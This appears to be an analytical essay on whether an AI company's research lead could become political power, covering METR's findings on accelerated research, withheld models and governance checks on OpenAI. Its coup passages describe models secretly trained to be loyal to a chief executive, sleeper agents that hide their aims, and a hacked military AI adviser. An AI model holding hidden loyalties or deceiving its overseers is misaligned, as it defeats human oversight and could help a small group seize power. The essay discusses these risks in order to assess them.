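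Zhang and Zhang also describe a force that works against a leader pulling away. Customers care how good a model is relative to the alternatives, so each rival's improvement reduces the value of the models a company already has. They call this the Red Queen effect, because even the leader has to keep investing to stay where it is. Their simulation of the industry produced the same patterns, but it contained the same mechanisms as the theory, so it can't show that the real market works this way.

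The evidence so far suggests user data hasn't been decisive. OpenAI had by far the most users at the end of 2023, but two months later it lost the top score to Anthropic, which had far fewer. Korinek and Vipra say user data isn't the main source of quality gains. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that learning from data can favour the company that is behind if each additional batch helps less than the one before. Developers can instead use computing power to generate much of their training material, and the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero needed problems with checkable answers but no user data.

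Data from customers' use could become more valuable as people give models longer jobs. A developer learns little from a chat about a recipe, but could learn much more from a record of a model working for two days on a company's software, including its errors and whether the customer kept the result. Such records are also harder to find on the Internet, so if they became important, the company with the most business customers would benefit. Google would still benefit from its YouTube data, and xAI from the posts on X. A study cited by Korinek and Vipra found that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, so developers without such products can't assume they will get data for free.

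### Why the same lag can become a larger lead

Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months and that the leader is *L* months ahead. If both companies follow the same curve, the leader is

2^(*L*/*d*)

times as capable as the follower. With a lag of four months, the result depends heavily on the pace of progress:

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a four-month lag |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times |
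| 1 month | 16 times |
| Half a month | 256 times |

In all of these cases, the follower reaches each level exactly four months after the leader, but the gap in capability widens because the leader does more in four months than it used to. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, makes this argument in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). She thinks that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, there is a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months would quickly develop AI far more powerful than its competitors'.

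Saying that one model is several times as capable as another only makes sense on a measure that can double. That measure could be the length of task a model can finish or the amount of research it can do per day. Points on the Epoch index don't work this way, because the index is designed so that progress adds points rather than multiplying the score. A 16-fold advantage on one measure could matter less than it sounds if the follower's model is already good enough for the job.

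The formula assumes that the leader improved at the same rate throughout the last *L* months. If it improved at the four-month doubling rate for two months and then at the one-month rate for two more, its advantage would be 2^(0.5 + 2), or about 5.7 times rather than 16. A short burst of rapid progress produces only part of the gap in the table.

It also assumes that both companies speed up equally, though with a lag, but they might not, because the leader has the better model to do research with. Suppose the leader starts out twice as capable and begins to double every two months, while the follower keeps doubling every four. A year later the leader is 16 times as capable. The follower is then where the leader was eight months earlier, so Epoch's method would put the lag at eight months. But at its own pace the follower would need another 16 months to reach the leader's present level. A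 backward-looking lag is therefore especially misleading when one company is accelerating.

Diffusion works against this. Say that the follower recovers a fraction *k* of the gap each month by learning from the leader's products and publications, and measure the gap in doublings. The gap then settles at

(1/*d*ₗ − 1/*d*ₓ) / *k*

where *d*ₗ and *d*ₓ are the doubling times that the leader and the follower could manage by their own efforts. If these are one month and two months, and *k* is 25%, the gap stops growing at two doublings, so the leader stays four times as capable. If the leader halves *k* by blocking distillation, the gap settles at four doublings, or 16 times. So long as followers can learn something from the leader, a faster leader gets a larger advantage but not one that grows forever.

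### Whether the loop keeps going

In 2024, Korinek and Vipra described an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a laboratory with better internal models makes faster progress on the next version. They thought this loop could let the leader keep pulling ahead, as long as progress doesn't become difficult too quickly.

Suppose that each doubling of capability makes research *s* times as fast, and that the next doubling takes *h* times as much work. Each doubling then takes *h*/*s* times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if *s* is greater than *h*. If *s* is 1.5 and *h* is 1.2, the ratio is 0.8, and a first doubling of four months is followed by doublings of 3.2 months, then about 2.6. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would take only 20 months in total. That can't happen, so at some point a shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments would have to reduce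 *s* or raise *h*. If *s* is instead 1.2 and *h* is 1.5, the ratio is 1.25, and the doublings take four months, five months and then more than six. AI still speeds up research in that case, but not enough to stop each doubling from taking longer than the last.

The loop could run for a year or two before it reached any of these limits, and that might be all a leading company needed. It also favours companies with a lot of computing power, because both the AI systems doing the research and their experiments run on chips. Epoch AI lists running experiments among the things that become harder for developers with less compute. A follower with less compute could copy the leader's best model exactly and still run fewer copies of it.

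### What researchers have measured

Much of the early evidence was about code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer at the company was producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Programming is also only part of research. If it took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.8 times as fast.

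Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied several economic models to the same figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa, 2026). He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

Other estimates for the same period were lower. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times shortly before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. In METR's *Featured Research*, a survey of 349 technical workers gives a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, though METR sees reasons to doubt that the gain is so large. People aren't good at judging how much AI helps them. In May, METR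 (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. It objected to the company's reliance on a small staff survey and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion.

METR then got a much closer look from 12 August to 29 October, when it studied Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. Its report of 5 November, which Zvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the company had made about two years' progress in one.

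METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't achieved this by increasing its training compute more quickly. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this number is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI still helped mostly by assisting human researchers, though there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff had given them with little thought and the company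 as a whole plainly hadn't become 12 times as fast.

The main estimate has weaknesses too. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve faster at these than at research. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR's researchers disagreed about parts of the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. But the result surprised METR's team, who hadn't expected much acceleration, so they probably weren't looking for a dramatic number.

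METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop the loop over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and wasn't confident of this conclusion. A doubling of pace over one year could come from a self-reinforcing loop or from a large one-off gain as researchers learned to use their tools. Another year of data would help distinguish these explanations more than argument would.

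Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If so, Anthropic has methods that its competitors don't fully know. But they have learned that doubling the pace is possible, and GPT-3's history suggests that knowing this is valuable on its own.

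METR's report led several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated its timelines that autumn. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance that 2027 will bring a superintelligence able to automate all AI research at somewhat under 50%. He says he disagrees with AI Futures on this, so the group's figure is presumably 50% or more. Zvi thinks some people overreacted to a few new points on a graph, when OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the same trend for months. These forecasts extrapolate a trend that METR measured at one company, so any uncertainty about the trend carries over to them. They also concern when a company will automate its research, not how far ahead of the others it will be.

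### If everyone speeds up

If Anthropic's progress speeds up, a one-company outcome becomes more likely only if its rivals don't match the speedup. A rival that was level with Anthropic in October 2025 and kept improving at the old pace would now be about a year behind. The products show no such gap. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch index.

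OpenAI may have accelerated by a similar amount. It also uses its models for research and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Part of Anthropic's progress could also have been catching up, since OpenAI held the top score for most of the year METR studied. In either case the race would be faster but no less equal, although by the formula above even a constant lag would be worth more. The remaining explanation is that Anthropic does have a larger lead, but in models nobody outside the company can use.

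### Models that stay inside the company

Every developer has a model for some time before its customers do. If a follower's new product matches one that the leader released some months ago, then

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay is the time from finishing a model to releasing it. If the releases are four months apart, and the leader waited three months while the follower waited two weeks, the follower is really six and a half months behind. If the leader never releases its best model, the public dates can't reveal the lead at all.

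Public scores can understate a company's lead when it has a stronger model that it hasn't released. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, a point above Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Those scores suggest a gap of two months or less. But a commenter in the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* pointed out that Anthropic already had Claude Mythos internally in February. The commenter also allowed for Moonshot's much shorter release delay, and gave a rough estimate of about six months for the true gap, three times what the public scores suggest.

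The gap between internal and public models also hid much of the acceleration at Anthropic. The company had published a figure of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer models that customers couldn't use. Zvi notes that someone looking only at the public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. METR's report covers three unreleased models that public benchmarks couldn't measure. Anthropic finished training these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October.

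Other developers also held models back that autumn. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but at first restricted access, 9to5Google and Business Today reported. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had a successor on sale within two months. A model with Astra's fault might not be safe to use for internal research either, so withholding a model doesn't always give a company an advantage.

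When a company does use a withheld model for its own research, rivals can't distil it or use it in their own research. They also can't study what it does well to work out which new training methods are worth trying, as DeepSeek and Moonshot could after o1. If a company sells a model that doubles the speed of research, its competitors can buy the same help. If it keeps the model to itself for six months, it gains on them by up to as much progress as they make in that time. The gain is smaller when the competitors' own models are nearly as good, as they have been so far. Cotra would like the law to require companies to sell any model they use internally, with a third party checking that they comply.

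A company that withholds its best model gives up some of its other advantages. It can't spread that model's training cost over customers or collect data from their use of it. It also loses sales to any competitor that releases a model better than its second-best. It could make up the money by selling older models or raising funds from investors. Anthropic's public share offering in November, which Scripps News had said could be the largest ever, would help it do so, although shareholders who have paid that much will presumably want it to sell its best model. A company that withholds a model for only a few months may still lose very little.

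Developers could let others see how far ahead they are without giving them the model. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed this as a way to follow progress across the industry. Perplexity depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so a fair comparison would need every company to use the same test. The comparison would also have to include unreleased models, which a company trying to pull away unnoticed would have a strong reason to leave out.

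## How a technical lead could become political power

A company with a large technical lead might become the richest in history and still have to obey the law. Commercial dominance means that customers have little choice but to buy from one seller. Political power here means that the company can make decisions for people who never agreed to deal with it, and enforce them even when a government objects. Standard Oil dominated American oil refining, but it had to comply when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911.

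People who worry about a one-company route to AGI think a future AI company might turn its technical lead into political power. The mildest way requires only customers who can't easily leave, and there are already small examples of it. The most extreme is a coup, which would take AI far stronger than today's.

### Depending on one supplier

A supplier's leverage over a customer depends on what the customer would do without it. Let *V*₁ be what the leader's model is worth to the customer, *V*₂ what the customer would gain from the best alternative after paying for it, and *S* the cost of switching. The most the leader can demand, in money or in other concessions, is

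*V*₁ − *V*₂ + *S*

Suppose the leader's model is worth $100 million to a tax authority, the best alternative would be worth $90 million, and switching would cost $5 million. The leader can then demand at most $15 million. If the alternative were worth only $20 million, the leader could demand up to $85 million for the same model. A company that widens its lead over rivals therefore gains leverage even over customers who get nothing new from it.

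In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Grogan points out that defence contractors had built their own systems on such models, so a change in a model supplier's policy could disrupt systems the government had bought from those contractors. This raises *S* in the formula. Despite this risk, the government stopped using Claude, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the next day, so Anthropic couldn't stop the military from getting AI elsewhere.

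OpenAI's agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, limits that Grogan considers the same in substance as Anthropic's. So a second supplier protects a customer from being cut off, but not from terms that both suppliers want.

A supplier can also influence its customers without refusing them anything. In AXRP's August 2025 podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that Elon Musk was already changing the instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make it promote political views he liked. Newspaper owners have long done something similar, and readers who dislike it can buy another paper. This influence would matter more if most people and officials got their information and advice from one model, because they would have nothing to compare it with.

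Anthropic's handling of Mythos in 2026 is a more benign example. The model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic at first limited access to its own staff and selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. These organisations could use it to repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. This was a sensible precaution, but it also meant that a private company decided who could protect themselves first, without any publicly agreed rules.

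None of this is political power yet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) observes that people who hand decisions to AI haven't lost control as long as they can still replace it or revise the arrangement. This is a useful test for a government. A ministry passes if it keeps its staff and has a second supplier, but it might fail if it has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work and runs on a model that no rival can match.

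### When only the leader's AI can defend against the leader's AI

Cotra thinks people will come to depend on AI most heavily for defence. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already use it to find and repair flaws that other people's AI could exploit. Later, auditors might need it to detect fraud too fast and subtle for them to follow, and the public might need it to filter out extremely persuasive propaganda. If intelligent drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, police forces might need drones of their own.

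This is manageable while several companies are about equally capable, because a government can use one company's AI to guard against another's. Cotra's concern is what happens if faster research turns a lead of a few months into a vast gap in capability. Every other AI might then be too weak to help, and people would have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". (She uses Claude as her example, but the argument applies to any leader.)

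She sees two ways for the company to use this position. It could sell its AI to the police and the army while training it to follow the company's values or the chief executive's orders. The government would then in effect be run by double agents. Or the company could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

The argument depends on a defender needing AI roughly as good as the attacker's, which is plausible for some threats but not all. A paper ballot or a control system with no network connection is hard to hack however clever the attacker is. Defenders can also inspect their own software before an attacker sees it. But an attacker may need only one flaw that the defender has missed, and disconnecting everything important would be very expensive.

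Cotra accepts that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable at present, so her argument is a forecast.

### What a coup needs from other people

The fullest account of the extreme case is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say this would take AI far more capable than that of 2025, able to surpass the best human experts at things like designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

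Forethought counts over 200 successful coups by ordinary means between 1950 and 2010, though hardly any in mature democracies. On AXRP, Davidson cited the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that plotters succeed when soldiers believe the rest of the army has already accepted the new leader. That is why plotters seize radio stations, and why a few battalions can be enough. The other soldiers may dislike the coup, but they don't want to be on the losing side of a fight.

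People plotting to seize power need many others to help or at least stay out of the way, and they still need cooperation once they have it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because the country was doing badly and much of society wouldn't cooperate. Forethought identifies three ways advanced AI could remove this need for other people.

**An AI workforce loyal to one leader.** Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist. An AI that replaces them does whatever its developers trained it to do, and a leader has a strong incentive to have it trained to obey him. His request may not need to sound sinister. Forethought imagines an AI company replacing its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers object that these would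 reduce productivity. The system would then carry out harmful orders as long as they were legal.

A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Models descended from a few compromised ones might eventually run government offices and weapons. A large human conspiracy usually leaks because everyone in it has to keep the secret, but this plan might need no human accomplices. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. But Forethought says the deception that developers can train today is basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very hard to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without somebody noticing.

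**Exclusive access.** A plotter's rivals can usually hire equally good lawyers, strategists and security experts. If only a few people could use AI that was much better than any human expert, their opponents would have no equivalent help. Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse, because outside inspectors with weaker AI might miss a loyalty that a stronger AI had hidden.

### Concentration inside a company

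Access can become concentrated in a few AI projects or in a few people within one project, and more competition addresses only the first problem. Access may concentrate in fewer projects because costs rise, because research speeds up most for the leader, and possibly because a government decides to merge everyone's work. Within a project, companies have good safety reasons to let fewer people use dangerous models without restrictions, but a chief executive could demand a personal exemption. As AI takes over research, companies also need fewer researchers, the people best placed to notice that something is wrong.

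Three companies could have equally good models and equal market shares while only five executives at each had full use of its best model. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which measures market concentration, would be the same if thousands of employees had access. This is why Forethought thinks the risk would be serious even with several similarly capable companies, though higher with a single leader.

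Arms manufacturers are an obvious comparison. They make everything an army needs for a coup but, as far as Davidson knows, have never staged one. He sees two obstacles. Their weapons need soldiers, who work for the state, and there are several manufacturers, who would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and a single dominant AI supplier would remove the second. Companies have helped overthrow governments before, but these were typically rich American companies operating in much poorer countries.

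### From a research lead to a private army

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company that starts with no weapons or soldiers takes over. The left-hand column below outlines the scenario, and the other columns set out what each step would require and who might prevent it.

| What happens | What must be true | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's AI takes over AI research and speeds it up | AI can do the research without people, and rivals can't keep pace | Employees, directors, chip suppliers, and officials if they know about it |
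| AI and robots replace all the staff and produce years of inventions in months | Machines can do physical work as well as office work | Employees, until they lose their jobs, and directors |
| The company takes in trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots | Investors and customers keep paying, and the company can get land, electricity and materials | Regulators, planning authorities, power companies, investors and suppliers |
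| The government tries to break the company up, and the chief executive orders his robots to make an army of tiny drones | The AI obeys, and the factories can switch to weapons before anyone intervenes | The army, and the company's AI if its developers trained it to refuse |
| The drones attack key officials, and he declares himself acting head of state | The drones get past all defences, and the surviving forces don't fight back | The rest of the armed forces, other countries, and anyone with comparable AI |

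The first three steps could all be legal, so a government that waited for a crime would not act until the fourth. By then the company's employees would be gone, and they are most of the people who could have warned the government. But the third step would be very hard to hide. A company building factories and robots on this scale would need permits, power lines and thousands of suppliers, and governments would have plenty of time to ask what it was doing.

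METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence for the first step, although AI there still mostly assists human researchers. Evidence for the second step is fragmentary. Language models can control simulated robots to some extent, but no leading AI company has come close to replacing its staff. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate and could eventually cost under $1, but acknowledges that robots can't yet match people at most physical work. The money investors already put into AI is a modest start on the third step. For instance, Anthropic raised $30 billion in one round in February 2026.

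The last two steps rest entirely on forecasts. As Sienicki and Sienicki say about AI catastrophes in general, evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole pathway. METR's findings make the step in the first row of the table more likely, but they aren't evidence that a chief executive could defeat an army.

### Force, land and electricity

Unlike a state, an AI company has no army. Its data centres and factories stand on land that a government controls, and most of them need electricity that the government could cut off. A court can freeze the company's bank accounts, and the police can arrest its directors. Critics reasonably ask how any amount of intelligence would overcome these obstacles.

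The government might not want to use its power over the company in time. If the company supplied much of the country's economic output, closing it would cause a depression. Forethought also compares AI with oil, because governments that live on revenue from a natural resource tend to become less accountable to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from one AI company might become reluctant to confront it.

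Forethought's other answer is that plotters have never needed to defeat the whole army, but this is less convincing for a company than for a general. According to Singh, a few battalions can succeed because other soldiers think the army has changed sides. An attack by a company's drones would give them no reason to think so, and might well unite the army against the company. The precedent would fit better if the company controlled AI that soldiers relied on. In another of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the military's AI adviser and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup already has broad support. A company that supplied the adviser wouldn't need to hack it, but this would work only if the army had come to trust a single product.

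### Factories take time

The scenario also requires an enormous amount of manufacturing. A company that had 10,000 general-purpose robots and used them to build more would need about ten doublings to reach 10 million. That would take two and a half years if each doubling took three months, but a decade if each took a year, and voters might replace the government several times in that decade. These numbers are made up, but they show that the speed of manufacturing can matter as much as the speed of research.

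Forethought calculates that an AI project might be able to run one to ten billion copies of a human-level system by 2030, if each copy needs no more computing than a human brain is thought to use. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of five to fifty billion people. Forethought expects such a workforce to do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Proponents also expect AI to make manufacturing much faster.

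But most of these workers would be software, which can't do physical work by itself. Mines, power stations and machine tools would all have to expand too. Small drones are a partial exception because they are cheap and an ordinary factory could make a lot of them. That is presumably why the scenario uses drones instead of tanks, and it makes a sudden attack on a capital more plausible than lasting control of a country.

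### Rivals and military safeguards

The plot also fails if other companies have AI that is nearly as good, as they do now. Davidson agrees that this matters a great deal, and thinks two independent developers would provide much of the protection that a larger number would, because each could examine the other's models for hidden loyalties. An army could let one company's AI control a robot and give another company's AI the power to shut it down. Proponents reply that rivals may not stay close once AI is doing most of the research.

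Davidson also told AXRP that even a company far ahead of its rivals would still face difficulties. Somebody might develop a better test years later and find the hidden loyalty in a stored copy of an old model, or records of the training data might reveal it. An automated army would consist of hundreds of different systems, which contractors and security staff would check, rather than identical robots all running the company's flagship model. Davidson thinks keeping secret control of all of them might be impossible.

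The chief executive would also have to trust the AI. A model that can pretend to serve the army while serving him might be able to pretend to serve him too. Davidson doesn't expect this risk to deter everyone, since a company may believe its own tests are better than anything outsiders have. But it should worry someone with a comfortable life and a lot to lose.

### The "singleton fallacy"

Grogan calls it the "singleton fallacy" to think that one company could build AGI first, control it and decide how everyone else gets to use it. He argues partly that models have become interchangeable commodities, which goes too far for the reasons given earlier. He also makes a political argument, claiming that no private company has ever been allowed to govern a dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) on its own terms, and that AGI won't be an exception. His examples are nuclear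 technology, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography.

This is one author's reading of history, in a preprint, and the examples don't all support it equally well. The US government developed nuclear weapons itself, so it never had to take them from a company that was ahead. Grogan concedes that strong encryption spread beyond the government's control, though he thinks the government had first established that the state is entitled to access. Still, the examples show that governments care about controlling technologies of this kind and usually get a large say.

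Grogan's precedents don't cover a technology that weakens the government's ability to enforce its decisions, which is what Cotra and Forethought fear, because no telephone company could have defended itself against the US Army. The precedents are strong evidence about the next few years, when AI companies will still need the state's permission for almost everything, but weaker evidence about a company with AI far beyond anything the state has.

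### If the state takes control instead

Even if Grogan is right, power could still end up with a very small number of people in government. A commenter on Cotra's essay thought that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that it would create its own problems of concentrated power. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the US government puts all advanced AI development into one project. The project's director secretly makes its systems loyal to himself, the army adopts them, and combat robots surround the White House on his orders.

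Davidson thinks a head of state has an easier route than a company in one important respect. A president could openly ask for loyal military systems on the grounds that he is commander-in-chief, and might persuade a court that no law forbids it, whereas a company would have to hide any loyalty it built into them. But the company would get exclusive access to its best AI automatically, while a president would have to intervene to obtain it.

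On the AXRP podcast, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% and called the number "very made up". He got there partly by supposing that two of the less likely steps each had a 40% chance, which gives 16% for both, and then wondered whether the total should be higher because either a company or a president might try. The estimate therefore covers attempts by either, and he didn't say how much of it comes from company attempts.

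## Who could restrain the company in the lead

A number of people and organizations would have chances to stop a company before it could use AI to defy a government. Some are inside the company or have agreements with it. At OpenAI, these include the board of the nonprofit that controls the business, two state attorneys general and Microsoft. The federal government can also investigate a company, refuse to buy from it or take it over. Most of these parties can act only on particular occasions, and several have already tried to restrain a company, with mixed results.

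### The founders' quarrel over control

In 2017, OpenAI's founders argued over who would control the for-profit company they were planning. They wanted a for-profit because they had concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars, more than a nonprofit could raise. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive.

In an email to Musk that September, Sutskever and Brockman objected that the structure under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). Musk had said he didn't want such control, but they thought his conduct in the negotiation showed that it mattered a great deal to him.

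A longer extract in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* gives Sutskever and Brockman's reasons. OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, so they saw no sense in a structure that would let Musk create one himself. Musk had argued that their greatest power was the ability to leave. They replied that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI.

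They also doubted Altman, writing in the same month that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgements. They asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018, and Altman became chief executive.

OpenAI published its selection of the emails to rebut Musk's lawsuit, so it isn't a neutral record. But the emails show that the founders didn't think good intentions were enough, including their own. Yet they wanted OpenAI itself to be far ahead. Two months before the email to Musk, Sutskever had listed an "overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things OpenAI needed. If OpenAI was to have a commanding lead and no one person was to control it, its internal structure would have to provide the restraint.

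### The dismissal of Altman

OpenAI's 2019 structure put a for-profit company under the control of the nonprofit's board. The board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Fortune (2023) reported that the board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no details.

Altman was back within five days. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. Musk had been right that the ability to leave was a great power, but the staff used it to support the chief executive against the board that was supposed to supervise him.

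Nobody disputed the board's legal right to dismiss Altman. It lost because it would have been left running a company with no staff, and because it never persuaded those staff that it had a good reason. A board with clear evidence that a chief executive was planning to seize power might do better. A board might also do better if AI had already replaced most of the researchers, because a threat to resign would matter less. But the board would then depend on the AI systems following its instructions rather than those of the dismissed chief executive.

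### What the nonprofit and the attorneys general can still do

Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, began a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to pursue a public purpose as well as profit.

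Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions on which Jennings decided not to object:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the business, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can order precautions, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
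- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not also sit on the board of the business. One of them is the chair of the safety committee, who may attend the other board's meetings.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

This is a considerable improvement on the original proposal, and it shows that a state official can change the structure of a leading AI company. Jennings had unusual standing to do so because under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

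Two directors are a weak check because they are a small part of the board. The same people can hold most of the seats on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be supervising themselves. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Altman's dismissal looks like an exception, but it mostly supports Weissman's view because it lasted less than a week.

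Halting a release would not restrain a company that gains its advantage by using its best model only internally. The committee can oversee how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it could object to internal use on safety grounds. But it's unclear whether a plan to get far ahead of everyone else would count as a safety issue. The directors could choose to cite the charter's promise not to "unduly concentrate power", which is part of the mission the business must carry out.

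The attorneys general have reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions. Bonta has promised to keep "a close eye" on the company, and Jennings has said her office isn't shy about suing, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain. But their agreements concern governance and charitable purpose. Unless OpenAI tells them, they have no routine way of learning that its newest model has begun to do most of the company's research.

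### If OpenAI declares that it has AGI

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was for years the only large commercial agreement that depended on the arrival of AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI licensed it only "pre-AGI" technology. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have no commercial rights to AGI itself. The clause was meant to stop Microsoft from owning AGI, but it would have left AGI entirely to OpenAI.

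*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) covers the changes since then. The 2023 terms come from documents that The Information reported on, and the companies announced the other terms.

| Agreement | How the parties would know it was AGI | What would change for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board decides | It gets no commercial rights to the AGI |
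| 2023 | OpenAI has systems able to earn its early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total | As before |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel of experts verifies it | It stops receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue and loses its rights to confidential research methods, but keeps its rights to models and products until 2032 |
| April 2026 | Makes no difference to payments | It keeps a licence to models and products until 2032, no longer exclusive, and receives a capped share of revenue until 2030 |

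The panel mattered because OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early. Quartz (2026) puts the payments to Microsoft at 20% of revenue, so under the 2025 terms a successful declaration would have saved OpenAI a great deal of money. Microsoft (2026) describes the payments under the latest amendment as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder agrees.

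That is clearly true of the revenue, but it's less clear for the research methods, which the April announcement doesn't mention. Under the 2025 terms (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft's access to these methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The terms counted any model intended only for internal use as research, so Microsoft would have kept OpenAI's commercial models after AGI but could have lost access to the unreleased ones, which matter most if AI is speeding up research. If that term still applies, declaring AGI would make OpenAI's research more exclusive at a particularly bad time.

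Microsoft is now a better safeguard against a one-company outcome than it was under the 2019 contract. It has a licence to OpenAI's models, including those made after AGI, and since October 2025 it has been free to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. But Microsoft isn't independent of OpenAI in the way that Anthropic is, because it shares OpenAI's models and would gain a lot if OpenAI won. It held about 27% of OpenAI's business after the restructuring.

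### What Musk's lawsuit settled

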